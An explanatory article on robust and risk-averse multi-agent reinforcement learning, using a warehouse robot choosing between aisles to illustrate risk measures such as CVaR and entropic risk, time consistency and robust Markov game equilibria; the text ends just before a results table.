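# Robust and Risk-Averse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: What Each Approach Protects Against

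## Markov games and where uncertainty enters

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its environment, chooses actions and receives a reward, a number that rates how well things went. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. This usually happens in a simulator, because trial and error with real machines is slow and expensive. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control robot hands, swarms of quadrotors, traffic signals and the voltage of a power grid, and then disturbed them. Agents tuned for good teamwork in the undisturbed simulator often failed under these disturbances.

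Robust and risk-averse methods try to prevent such failures. Which ones they prevent depends on what their designers expect to go wrong, and this is easiest to describe using Markov games, the model that most of this work uses.

### The Markov game

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game, in 1953. Michael Littman proposed it as the framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1994. It consists of:

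- players, numbered 1 to m;
- states s, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- actions, with a separate set for each player; the joint action a collects everyone's choice, and aᵢ is the choice of player i;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the players take joint action a in state s;
- rewards rᵢ(s, a), one function per player;
- a horizon H, the number of stages after which the game ends.

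At each stage, the players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each player then receives its reward, and the game moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action. Games without a fixed end use a discount factor γ below 1 instead of the horizon, so a reward t stages away is multiplied by γᵗ.

A policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the probability with which player i takes each action in each state. The return of player i is the sum of its rewards over one run of the game, and the expected return is the average over all the runs that chance and the players' policies can produce:

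Vᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s(1), a(1)) + … + rᵢ(s(H), a(H)) ],

where s(t) and a(t) are the state and the joint action at stage t. Traditionally, as Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out, agents maximise this average and nothing else. A certain return of 7 and an even gamble between 0 and 14 then count as equally good.

Real agents rarely see the whole state, so each must act on its own history of observations. When the agents share a common reward, this model is called a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that a team that sees the full state can use ordinary single-agent methods by treating the joint action as a single action. With only local observations, finding the best team policy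 takes essentially doubly exponential computation in the worst case.

### Teams, opponents and equilibria

In a shared-reward game, all players have the same reward function, so the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected return. In a purely competitive two-player game, the players' rewards sum to zero. All other games are mixed, and theorists use "general-sum" for games without the zero-sum restriction.

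Many seemingly cooperative tasks are mixed-motive. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) study games in which each player receives a shared reward minus a penalty for its own effort, so the players want the same result but each would rather have the other do the work.

Outside shared-reward games there is no single best policy, because what is best for one player depends on the others. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Writing π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i, the condition is

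Vᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ.

An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two prisoners serve 7 years each if both confess and 2 years each if both lie. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Each prisoner serves a year less by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve 7 years. Even a team with a shared reward can have several equilibria. For example, two robots do well if both always pass on the left or both always pass on the right, but they collide if each follows a different rule.

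Suppose a device draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each player its part. The distribution it draws from is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player would gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the device's recommendations and do something else.

Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway together. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 6 and the second gets 2; if both go, they collide and get −10 each; if both wait, they get 0. A device that tosses a coin and sends one of them through gives each robot 4 on average. If one robot follows the device, the other would average −2 by always going and 1 by always waiting, so both do better by obeying. Without the device, in the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, each robot goes with probability one third and averages two thirds.

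Theorists often work with the CCE because Nash equilibria are hard to find, for reasons given in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026). Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players in a one-shot game, so researchers expect no efficient general algorithm. In general-sum Markov games, the number of samples needed to learn one can grow exponentially with the number of players. By contrast, linear inequalities define the CCEs of a one-shot game, and simple learning rules can approach them. If each player's average regret per round (what it would have gained by playing its best fixed action throughout) shrinks to zero, the distribution of joint play over time approaches the set of CCEs.

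### How agents learn

In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies or past versions of itself. The method produced superhuman programs for Go and chess, but Zhang and colleagues list convergence to poor strategies among its limitations.

In independent learning, each agent has its own learner and treats all other agents as part of the environment. The most widely used version is independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO). After each batch of play, every agent raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction of its previous value, usually about 20 per cent, in one update.

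Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that IPPO matched or beat more elaborate methods on many battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, even though in theory it should work badly. The other agents keep learning, so the environment keeps changing for each learner, and a learner cannot always tell chance in the environment from another agent's exploration. IPPO performed much worse without the clipping of policy updates. Qu and colleagues (2026) still treat it as the scalable baseline to beat.

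The third approach, central training with decentralised execution, dominates work on cooperative agents. During training, the algorithm can use any information, including the full state and the other agents' actions. Afterwards, each agent must act on its own observations alone. In one common form, a central critic, a network that estimates the team's return from all this information, guides the updates of the individual policies and is discarded after training. The central information helps the agents adapt to the simulator and to one another, but it gives them no experience of a different simulator or of agents they did not train with.

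### What a trained agent may have wrong

The nominal model is the environment, population or set of partners that the designers assumed in training. It can be wrong in several places.

Transition probabilities and rewards are the most studied sources of uncertainty. A floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a delivery may be worth less than the designers thought. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, cite health care and vehicle routing as fields where errors in the transition probabilities can seriously harm the performance of a policy that looked optimal. Rewards and transitions can also drift over time, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) sets a separate limit on how far each may deviate from the nominal model.

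An agent's observations may be wrong even when the environment behaves exactly as it did in training. The errors may come from a noisy sensor or from an attacker who chooses them to do the most harm.

Other agents may follow different policies from those seen in training, because a teammate is faulty, hostile, human or from another training run. In some tests, Li and colleagues replaced 10 or 20 per cent of an agent's behaviour with random or deliberately harmful actions.

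Finally, an agent in a very large population cannot keep track of individuals. Methods for this case use the mean field, which is the distribution of states over the population. This distribution may differ from the one in training.

Wrong transitions and wrong assumptions about partners are easy to confuse, since both reach an agent in the same form. The probability that player i faces when it takes action aᵢ is

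Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over the other players' joint actions a₋ᵢ.

A change in either the partner's behavior or the environment changes the result, and the agent sees only the result. But a partner can cause only what its available actions make possible, while a changed environment isn't limited in this way. A partner may also respond to what the agent does, and may have its own objective.

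Li and colleagues compared 13 disturbances to observations, actions and environments in more than 82,000 experiments. Agents that withstood noise in all agents' actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Bad results also occur when the nominal model is exactly right, because outcomes are random. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished this case from not knowing the probabilities. He argued that a business that knows the probability of every outcome can spread its losses over many ventures and book them as a fixed cost, but a business that doesn't know them can't. Researchers now usually call the first case risk and the second ambiguity.

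In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg used a thought experiment to show that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bettor wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of the ball drawn. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn for either colour. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, because red and black would each have to be less likely than one half. Ellsberg's own evidence for this pattern was informal, but he reported that an almost identical experiment by John Chipman strongly supported it.

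Worst-case reasoning does explain the choices. Suppose the bettor considers any share of red balls between 30 and 70 per cent possible and judges each bet by the least favourable share. A bet on either colour is then worth $30 from the second urn and $50 from the first. The range of shares is an ambiguity set, a set of alternatives to the nominal model that is searched for the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the mathematics that grew out of this idea. Most robust reinforcement learning applies the idea to transition probabilities.

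How long the uncertainty lasts also matters. Benyamine and colleagues distinguish static odds, which are drawn at random once, from odds that are redrawn at every step. If the redraws follow a known distribution, good and bad draws offset each other over time and the problem is close to ordinary risk. Static odds do not even out, and for some objectives they make an efficiently solvable problem NP-hard.

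### The robot and the short aisle

The following sections use the example of a warehouse robot that has to deliver a parcel. It can take a long aisle, which always brings a reward of 4, or a short one, which brings 10, or −20 if the aisle jams. The nominal jam probability is 0.1, so the short aisle's expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. For a jam probability p, the expected reward is 10 − 30p, which falls to 4 when p reaches 0.2. A robot that maximises its expected return under the nominal probability takes the short aisle, which is better on average than the long one as long as the true probability is below 0.2.

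None of this specifies what a jam is. The term has four possible interpretations, which all have the same nominal average of 7 but require different methods.

**A mechanical accident with known odds.** Long records show that one trip in ten ends in a jam. Over 1,000 trips, the owner can expect about 100 jams and a total reward within a few hundred of 7,000, which is Knight's fixed cost. The owner only has to decide how much a single trip with a reward of −20 matters. If it matters more than the average allows for, the robot needs a risk measure, a rule that turns the distribution of outcomes into one number and can give bad outcomes extra weight.

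The robot may not know the true probability of a jam. Suppose its estimate of 0.1 comes from two jams in 20 test trips. If the true probability were 0.25, about one such test in eleven would still produce two jams or fewer. The short aisle would then be worth only 2.5, and the loss would accumulate with each trip. After 1,000 trips, the robot would be about 1,500 worse off than if it had taken the long aisle. To guard against this error, it needs to plan for the worst case over an ambiguity set of jam probabilities, as in robust Markov games.

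Uncertainty can come from **a partner's choice**. Suppose an aisle jams when a second robot stops in it, which happened one time in ten in training. The data may look exactly like data from accidents. But a new partner may never stop there, or may always stop because it has learned that the first robot will go around. The first robot needs to be cautious about other players' decisions or practice with many different partners.

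Suppose 100 robots each take the short aisle in their own part of the warehouse. If jams are independent, about ten robots jam and the fleet collects roughly 700, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the total falls below zero. If jams instead come from a single software fault that stops every robot at once, the fleet collects 1,000 with probability 0.9 and −2,000 with probability 0.1. The average is still 700 and each robot faces the same odds as before, so a risk measure applied to one robot's return has the same value in both cases. The fleet needs a method that models common noise, which is randomness that affects the whole population together.

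## How risk and worst cases are measured

The short aisle averages 7 and the long aisle 4, but one trip in ten through the short aisle ends at −20. If the robot should guard against that outcome, it needs a scoring rule other than the average. Four common rules are a variance penalty, conditional value at risk (CVaR), entropic risk, and the worst case over an ambiguity set. Each gives the short aisle one score, which the robot compares with the long aisle's certain 4. Higher scores are better throughout. Finance texts usually measure losses instead, which reverses the signs.

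### Scoring the short aisle

The variance of a reward X is its average squared distance from the mean. A robot with a variance penalty maximises

E[X] − w · Var[X],

where the weight w sets how much it dislikes spread. The short aisle's variance is 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27² = 81, so it scores 7 − 81w. The long aisle has no variance and keeps its 4. The robot therefore switches to the long aisle once w exceeds 3/81, or about 0.037.

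Variance penalises good surprises as well as bad ones, as Petrik (2023) notes in *Safe RL*. A third aisle might bring 4 nine times out of ten and 34 otherwise. Its mean is 7 and its variance 81, the same as the short aisle's. With w = 0.05 it scores 2.95, so the robot prefers the long aisle, even though the third aisle never brings less and sometimes brings far more.

CVaR at level λ is the average outcome in the worst fraction λ of cases. The worst fifth of trips through the short aisle consists of the tenth of trips that jam and an equal number that go well, so CVaR at λ = 0.2 is (−20 + 10)/2 = −5, and the robot takes the long aisle. For λ from 0.1 to 1, CVaR is 10 − 3/λ, which reaches 4 at λ = 0.5. For λ at or below 0.1, the worst cases are all jams, so CVaR is −20.

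A common shortcut finds the λ-quantile and averages everything at or below it. Petrik warns that this goes wrong when outcomes are discrete. Here the 20 per cent quantile is 10, every outcome lies at or below 10, and the shortcut returns the plain mean of 7. The correct formula is

CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / λ }.

For λ = 0.2 the maximum lies at z = 10 and equals 10 − (0.1 × 30)/0.2 = −5.

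The quantile is itself a popular risk measure, called value at risk (VaR). At the 20 per cent level, it stays at 10 however bad a jam gets. But Shapiro and Li (2026) show in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that adding an outcome with an arbitrarily small probability can change CVaR by any amount if the outcome is extreme enough. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of −100,000 would lower the short aisle's CVaR from −5 to about −505.

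Some authors count this sensitivity as a merit, because large losses ought to matter. But it also makes CVaR hard to estimate. Only ten of 1,000 simulated trips enter the average for the worst 1 per cent. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained neural networks to hedge against market losses. They fitted a curve to a larger group of bad outcomes and extrapolated it into the far tail. In extreme market scenarios, their policies lost less than policies trained on the plain average of the worst samples.

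Entropic risk takes in every outcome but weighs bad ones exponentially:

Ent(X) = −(1/τ) · log E[exp(−τX)],

where τ > 0 is the degree of risk aversion. With τ = 0.1, the expectation for the short aisle is 0.9 × e⁻¹ + 0.1 × e² ≈ 1.070, and −10 × log 1.070 ≈ −0.68. The jam has a tenth of the probability but supplies 0.739 of the 1.070. The third aisle, with its occasional 34, scores about 5.0 and beats the long one.

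Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Expectation* that, for small τ, entropic risk is close to the mean minus τ/2 times the variance. For the short aisle at τ = 0.01, this approximation gives 6.60 and the exact value is 6.56. At τ = 0.1 it gives 2.95 instead of −0.68, because variance doesn't measure how lopsided the outcomes are. The aisles score equally at a τ just above 0.05. As τ grows, the short aisle's score approaches its worst outcome, and at τ = 1 it is already −17.7.

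The effect of a given τ depends on the unit of reward. If the designers counted in tenths, so that a jam subtracted 200 instead of 20, the robot would need τ = 0.01 instead of 0.1 to make the same choices. Petrik gives this as one reason why entropic risk is often impractical. CVaR scales with the rewards, so its risk level would not need to change.

All these scores take the jam probability of 0.1 as given. The worst case over an ambiguity set does not. It is

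min over Q in the set of E_Q[X],

where Q is an alternative to the nominal distribution P₀, and E_Q is the average if Q is true. The designers still have to say which alternatives the set contains. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. With only two outcomes, this equals the change in the jam probability. A radius of 0.1 therefore lets the jam probability rise to 0.2, where the two aisles tie at 4. A radius of 0.15 admits 0.25, and the short aisle falls to 2.5.

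KL divergence measures the distance by ratios instead of differences:

KL(Q, P₀) = Σ Q(x) · log( Q(x) / P₀(x) ), summed over the outcomes x.

Raising the jam probability from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.044.

### The adversary behind a risk measure

CVaR and entropic risk seem to answer a different question from the ambiguity set, since they presuppose that the odds are right. Mathematically, however, they too are worst cases over alternative odds. Föllmer and Schied (2002) proved this in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* for all convex risk measures. With higher scores being better, these are the rules ρ with three properties:

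- if X never brings less than Y, then X does not score lower than Y;
- adding a certain amount c to the reward adds c to the score;
- a mixture of two rewards, say half of each, scores at least as much as the same mixture of their scores, so diversification never hurts.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the dual representation theorem states that ρ has these properties if and only if some penalty function α exists for which

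ρ(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + α(Q) }.

One can read this as a game. The robot chooses an aisle, and then an imaginary adversary tries to hurt the robot by replacing the true odds with any distribution Q. The replacement adds α(Q) to the robot's score. In *Convex and coherent risk measures* (2008), Föllmer and Schied describe the distributions Q as rival models of the world and the penalty as how seriously to take each one. A model with a high penalty affects the result only if it would be very bad for the robot.

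Föllmer and Schied set the penalty for a given Q to the largest amount by which ρ(X) exceeds E_Q[X] over all possible rewards X. The right-hand side is then at least ρ(X) for every Q. The harder part of the proof shows that for each X, the right-hand side equals ρ(X) for some Q.

The variance penalty does not correspond to any such adversary. It scored the third aisle at 2.95, but that aisle yields at least 4 in every case, so no choice of probabilities can lower its average below 4.

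For CVaR, the penalty is zero if the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/λ, and infinite otherwise. The permitted distributions therefore form an ordinary ambiguity set. With λ = 0.2, the adversary raises the jam probability from 10 to 50 per cent, and the average becomes 10 − 30 × 0.5 = −5, as before.

The entropic adversary can choose any probabilities Q for the outcomes that P₀ allows, but it incurs a penalty of KL(Q, P₀)/τ. Its best choice is to multiply each probability in P₀ by exp(−τX) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In the short aisle with τ = 0.1, this raises the jam probability to 0.739/1.070, or about 69 per cent, and lowers the average reward to −10.72. The KL divergence is 1.004, so the penalty is 1.004/0.1 = 10.04, and adding it to the average reward gives the robot a value of −0.68. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) note in *Tractable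 Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* that a larger τ makes the adversary stronger, and that the robot becomes risk-neutral as τ goes to zero.

KL divergence can also be capped instead of penalized. This gives the entropic value at risk (EVaR), whose adversary can change the probabilities without penalty until the divergence reaches −log λ. Grand-Clément (2026) describes the adversaries of CVaR, entropic risk and EVaR in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The comparison below shows how these three and the total-variation adversary act in the short aisle.

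| Rule | What the adversary may do | Jam probability it chooses | What it pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.15 | move up to 0.15 of the probability | 25% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Entropic risk, τ = 0.1 | choose any odds, at 10 times the KL divergence | 69% | 10.04 | −0.68 |
| CVaR, λ = 0.2 | multiply each probability by up to 5 | 50% | 0 | −5 |
| EVaR, λ = 0.2 | choose any odds with a KL divergence up to 1.61 | 86% | 0 | −15.9 |

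The robot behaves as if 69 per cent of trips jammed and it received 10.04 in compensation. The 69 per cent figure can be used to judge whether a given τ is sensible, even if nobody believes that trips jam that often.

The adversaries of CVaR, entropic risk and EVaR can only reweight outcomes that already have some probability under the nominal distribution. If the simulator contains no jams, multiplying their probability by five leaves it at zero, and a robot trained with CVaR will take the short aisle. The total-variation adversary could still introduce a 15 per cent chance of a jam, provided the designers had listed jams among the possible outcomes. The theorem makes risk aversion and robustness the same kind of calculation, but the protection depends on which alternatives the adversary can choose.

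### Which distribution the adversary may shift

The theorem applies to any random reward, so the designers have to decide which probabilities the adversary can change. In robust Markov games, it changes the transition probabilities. In the games of Mazumdar and colleagues, it can change the other players' strategies. The short aisle may get the same score under either adversary, but each prepares the robot for different events.

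Even when a single robot faces only mechanical accidents, there is still a choice between measuring risk over single trips and over a series of trips. For the short aisle, CVaR over the worst fifth of single trips is −5, so if each trip matters, the robot takes the long aisle. If its owner cares only about the average over 100 independent trips, the same risk measure at the same level favours the short aisle. In the worst fifth of such series, about 14 trips jam on average, and the reward per trip is still about 5.7.

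Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the cost of a single period after a system has reached a steady state. They point out that this criterion does not distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. A robot that jams on ten scattered trips out of a hundred scores the same as one that jams on ten trips in a row, although the second might miss a whole day's deliveries.

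### One shift or a shift at every step

When a task has several steps, the adversary can shift the odds of the whole run once or shift them anew at each step. Researchers call the first case static risk. For example, two fair coin tosses, each worth 0 or 1, total 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4. The worst half of the runs consists of all those that total 0 and half of those that total 1, so CVaR over the worst half is 0.5.

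Nested risk applies CVaR at each step, starting from the last. The second toss pays 0 in the worst half of its outcomes, so it is worth 0. The same is true of the first toss, so the two tosses together are worth 0.

The gap follows from Grand-Clément's formulas. With λ = 0.5, the static adversary can at most double the probability of any complete run, which raises the chance of two zeros in a row from 1/4 to 1/2. The nested adversary can double the probability of a zero at each toss, which quadruples the probability of that run and makes it certain. The difference grows with the number of steps. For 100 tosses, static CVaR is about 46 and nested CVaR is still 0.

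Static CVaR looks more reasonable here, but it can lead a robot to abandon its own plans. Suppose the robot may swap the second toss for a certain 0.4. If it always swaps, its total is 0.4 or 1.4, and the worst half averages 0.4. If it plans to toss again only if the first toss gives 0, the worst half averages 0.5, so it chooses this plan. But once the first toss gives 0, the worst half of the remaining toss is worth 0, which is less than 0.4. The robot therefore swaps, even though its plan already accounted for a first toss of 0.

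Before the first toss, a bad second toss made up only half of the worst half of outcomes, and a good second toss offset it. After the first toss, a bad second toss makes up the entire worst half. The plan was optimal at the start but stopped being optimal at a later stage, so it is not time-consistent in Shapiro and Li's terms.

Nested CVaR avoids such reversals. It also suits dynamic programming, the standard method for computing policies, which works backwards from the last stage and stores one value per state. One value per state is not enough for static CVaR, because the adversary's remaining allowance depends on what it did earlier in the run. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard conditions, every time-consistent measure has the step-by-step form of nested CVaR.

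Nesting makes the score hard to interpret. The two coin tosses are worth 0, but a single draw with the same three totals and probabilities is worth 0.5, even though only the timing differs. Nesting can also make agents far too cautious. In Petrik's comparison of several methods on five test problems, the nested CVaR policies did worse on all five than policies that ignored risk, and in one inventory problem they scored 0 against 40.6.

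Entropic risk does not force this choice when rewards are undiscounted, because an exponential turns a sum into a product:

E[exp(−τ(X₁ + X₂))] = E[ exp(−τX₁) · E[exp(−τX₂) | X₁] ].

Scoring the second toss involves taking a logarithm. When that score is added to the first toss and the sum is scored, the exponential cancels the logarithm. Scoring the total once therefore gives the same answer as scoring at each step. With τ = 1, each coin toss is worth 0.38 and the pair is worth 0.76 either way.

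The KL divergence for a whole run is the sum of the expected divergences at its steps, so an adversary penalized by KL divergence incurs the same total penalty whether it changes the odds of the run all at once or step by step. The CVaR adversary can instead change the odds without penalty up to a fixed limit, and nesting resets that limit at every step.

Entropic risk is the only time-consistent convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the total reward, apart from its two limits, the mean at τ = 0 and the worst outcome at τ = ∞. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer for this result. If doubling all rewards must also double the score, only the mean and the worst outcome remain, as Shapiro and Li note.

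*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that the result needs a constant τ, but discounting makes the effective τ fall over time. Multiplying a reward by the discount factor γ shrinks the gamble, and entropic risk penalises smaller gambles less relative to their size, so a reward t steps away is in effect scored with risk aversion τγᵗ. For example, a robot chooses an aisle on every trip, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1. To maximise the entropic score of its whole discounted return, it should take the long aisle on the first seven trips and the short one from the eighth trip on, when its effective τ has dropped below 0.05. But if it recalculates before each trip with τ = 0.1, it never takes the short aisle.

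Jonnalagadda and colleagues keep τ fixed and apply entropic risk at each step. This restores time consistency, and one value per state is enough. The resulting score differs from the entropic risk of the whole discounted return by an amount that shrinks in proportion to τ as τ approaches zero.

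## Uncertainty about the environment: robust Markov games

In a robust Markov game, every player plans for errors in the nominal model. Player i has an ambiguity set Uᵢ of environments, which differ in their transition probabilities or rewards, and it values a joint policy π by its worst expected return over this set:

Wᵢ(π) = min over P in Uᵢ of Vᵢ(π, P),

where Vᵢ(π, P) is player i's expected return if P is the true environment. The adversary that searches for the worst P cannot change the other players' policies. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, give each player its own radius and its own adversary, so a game with n agents becomes a game with 2n participants.

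### Working backwards from the last stage

An environment has a probability for every combination of state, joint action and next state, so a search over whole environments is hopeless in all but the smallest games. The robust Bellman recursion splits it into many small searches. If Wᵢ(s, h) is the worst-case value to player i of being in state s at stage h, then

Wᵢ(s, h) = Σ π(a | s) · [ rᵢ(s, a) + min over Q in Uᵢ(s, a) of Σ Q(s′) · Wᵢ(s′, h+1) ].

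The first sum runs over the joint actions a and the second over the next states s′. Uᵢ(s, a) contains the alternatives to the nominal distribution of the next state. The calculation has five steps:

1. Set the value of every state after the last stage to 0.
2. Go back one stage. For each state and joint action, find the distribution in Uᵢ(s, a) that gives the next state the lowest average value.
3. Add the reward for the joint action.
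4. Average over the joint actions, using the probabilities in the players' policies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the first stage.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two trips left, and a jam on the first puts it out of service for the second. The owner knows the long aisle well but allows for an error of 0.08 in the short aisle's jam probability of 0.1. On the last trip, the worst case is a jam probability of 0.18, so the short aisle is worth 10 − 30 × 0.18 = 4.6, more than the long aisle's 4. On the first trip, getting through the short aisle is worth 10 + 4.6 = 14.6 and a jam is worth −20, so the short aisle is worth 0.82 × 14.6 − 0.18 × 20 ≈ 8.4. The long aisle is worth 4 + 4.6 = 8.6. The robust robot therefore takes the long aisle first and the short one second, while a robot using the nominal model takes the short aisle both times.

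With total variation, step 2 is easy, because the adversary simply moves probability from the best next states to the worst one until it has used up the radius σ. Shi and colleagues use an equivalent formula with one unknown number z, similar to the formula for CVaR:

max over z of { E[min(X, z)] − σ · (z − min X) },

where X is the value of the next state and z lies between the lowest and highest values. On the robot's last trip, the maximum lies at z = 10 and equals 7 − 0.08 × 30 = 4.6.

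So far, the recursion only evaluates a given joint policy. To find an equilibrium, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues calculates the bracketed term for every player and joint action. It uses the results as the payoff table of a one-shot game, solves that game, and carries the players' values back to the previous stage.

### Why the worst cases must be separate

The recursion gives the right answer if the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses the worst case separately for each stage, state and joint action, and no choice limits another. The adversary can then make every later state as bad as possible without weakening its earlier choices, so the separate minima together give the minimum over whole environments. As in nested risk, the adversary gets its full allowance again at every step.

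Real errors are often linked, and a rectangular set is then too pessimistic. Suppose a route leads through two short aisles, and a maintenance van blocks one or the other on a fifth of all trips. The two jam probabilities add up to 0.2, but nobody knows how the van divides its time. The nominal model assumes 0.1 for each aisle, and a radius of 0.1 covers every possible split. If a jam in one aisle does not affect the other, the two aisles together are worth 20 − 30 × 0.2 = 14, however the van divides its time. The rectangular adversary can jam each aisle with probability 0.2, which lowers the total to 8, no more than two long aisles are worth.

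Without rectangularity, the problem can be NP-hard even for a single agent, according to *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026). *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) uses s-rectangular sets, an intermediate option in which errors in different states are separate but errors for different joint actions in the same state can be linked. For example, the adversary may have a fixed total error to divide among the joint actions in a state.

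A rectangular set can also make a player cautious about the wrong transitions. Many theorems assume a single radius σ for all of a player's transitions, and in the model that Wang studies, the adversary may move probability even to next states that the nominal model rules out. In the warehouse, it could jam the long aisle too. For a single trip, the short aisle would be worth 7 − 30σ and the long one 4 − 24σ, so the robot would keep taking the short aisle until σ reached 0.5. When only the short aisle is uncertain, the two aisles tie at a radius of 0.1.

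The contamination set is an even clearer case. In *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Jiao and Li (2024) let the adversary choose any next state with probability R; otherwise, the nominal model applies. The future is then worth 1 − R times its nominal average, plus R times the value of the worst state. The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect decisions. A player that guards against contamination therefore acts exactly like one that trusts the nominal model and discounts the future by a factor of 1 − R per stage. Its worst-case score is lower, but it is no more careful about jams than an ordinary player with a shorter planning horizon.

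### Robust equilibria

A robust Nash equilibrium is defined like a Nash equilibrium, but with worst-case returns in place of expected returns, so no player i can raise Wᵢ by changing only its own policy. The worst environment may differ between the player's old and new policies. The same replacement turns a CCE into a robust CCE. Every robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust CCE, so proving that a robust Nash equilibrium exists also proves that a robust CCE exists.

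For a finite horizon, finitely many states and actions, and closed rectangular sets, the existence of an equilibrium follows from the recursion. Each state at each stage becomes a one-shot game with finitely many actions, which always has a Nash equilibrium. For discounted games without a fixed end, the proof needs a fixed-point theorem, and an equilibrium exists if the states and actions are finite and the ambiguity sets are closed and bounded. McMahan and colleagues also prove existence for s-rectangular sets of rewards that depend on the players' own policies, provided that expected rewards are bounded below and the sets meet continuity and convexity conditions.

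Definitions of the robust CCE vary. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) defines it as a distribution over sets of independent policies and uses "fictitious" ambiguity sets. Wang explains that each of these sets surrounds the transition probabilities a player faces after averaging over the other players' actions, whereas the standard model has a separate set for each joint action.

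The two definitions can give very different scores. Suppose the short aisle jams exactly when a second robot stops in it, which happens half the time, and the radius is 0.5. In the standard model, a jam is certain if the second robot stops, and the adversary can raise the jam probability to 0.5 if the robot does not stop. The average jam probability is then 0.75, so the aisle is worth −12.5. The fictitious set starts from the average jam probability of 0.5, which the adversary raises to 1, so the aisle is worth −20. The first robot would also get −20 if its partner always stopped. The standard score does not protect against that case, because it is calculated with the partner still stopping only half the time.

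### From uncertain payoffs to uncertain simulators

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced robust one-shot games in 2006. Players in these games do not know the exact payoffs and have no probabilities for them, so each maximises their worst-case expected payoff. In 2011, Erim Kardeş, Fernando Ordóñez and Randolph Hall extended the idea to discounted Markov games, proved that equilibria exist, and applied the model to the control of queues.

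Zhang, Sun and colleagues brought this approach to reinforcement learning in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020). They were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies trained in simulation often performed poorly in practice. They modeled the uncertainty as an extra player, "nature", who picks the worst rewards for each agent in each state.

Zhang and colleagues' first algorithm was a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each joint action from experience. They proved that it converges if all the one-shot games that arise during learning have an equilibrium that is either the best possible outcome for every player or one where each player benefits when the other deviates. They considered these conditions restrictive.

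Their second algorithm, Robust-MADDPG, is designed for larger problems. It extends MADDPG, a method with centralised training and decentralised execution, by giving each agent another neural network that plays the role of nature. This network learns to output rewards that lower the agent's return, and a penalty keeps them close to the rewards the agent actually received. If the penalty was too weak, these rewards fell outside the ambiguity set, so the method only approximates a worst case over a fixed set.

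Zhang and colleagues tested Robust-MADDPG in four simple games in which agents move around a plane. They added random noise of strength λ to the rewards. For comparison, they used MADDPG and M3DDPG, a variant that trains agents for worst-case changes in the other agents' behaviour. In the game of keep-away, an agent tries to occupy a target while an opponent pushes it away. Against an opponent trained with Robust-MADDPG, the agents spent the following average number of steps per episode on the target:

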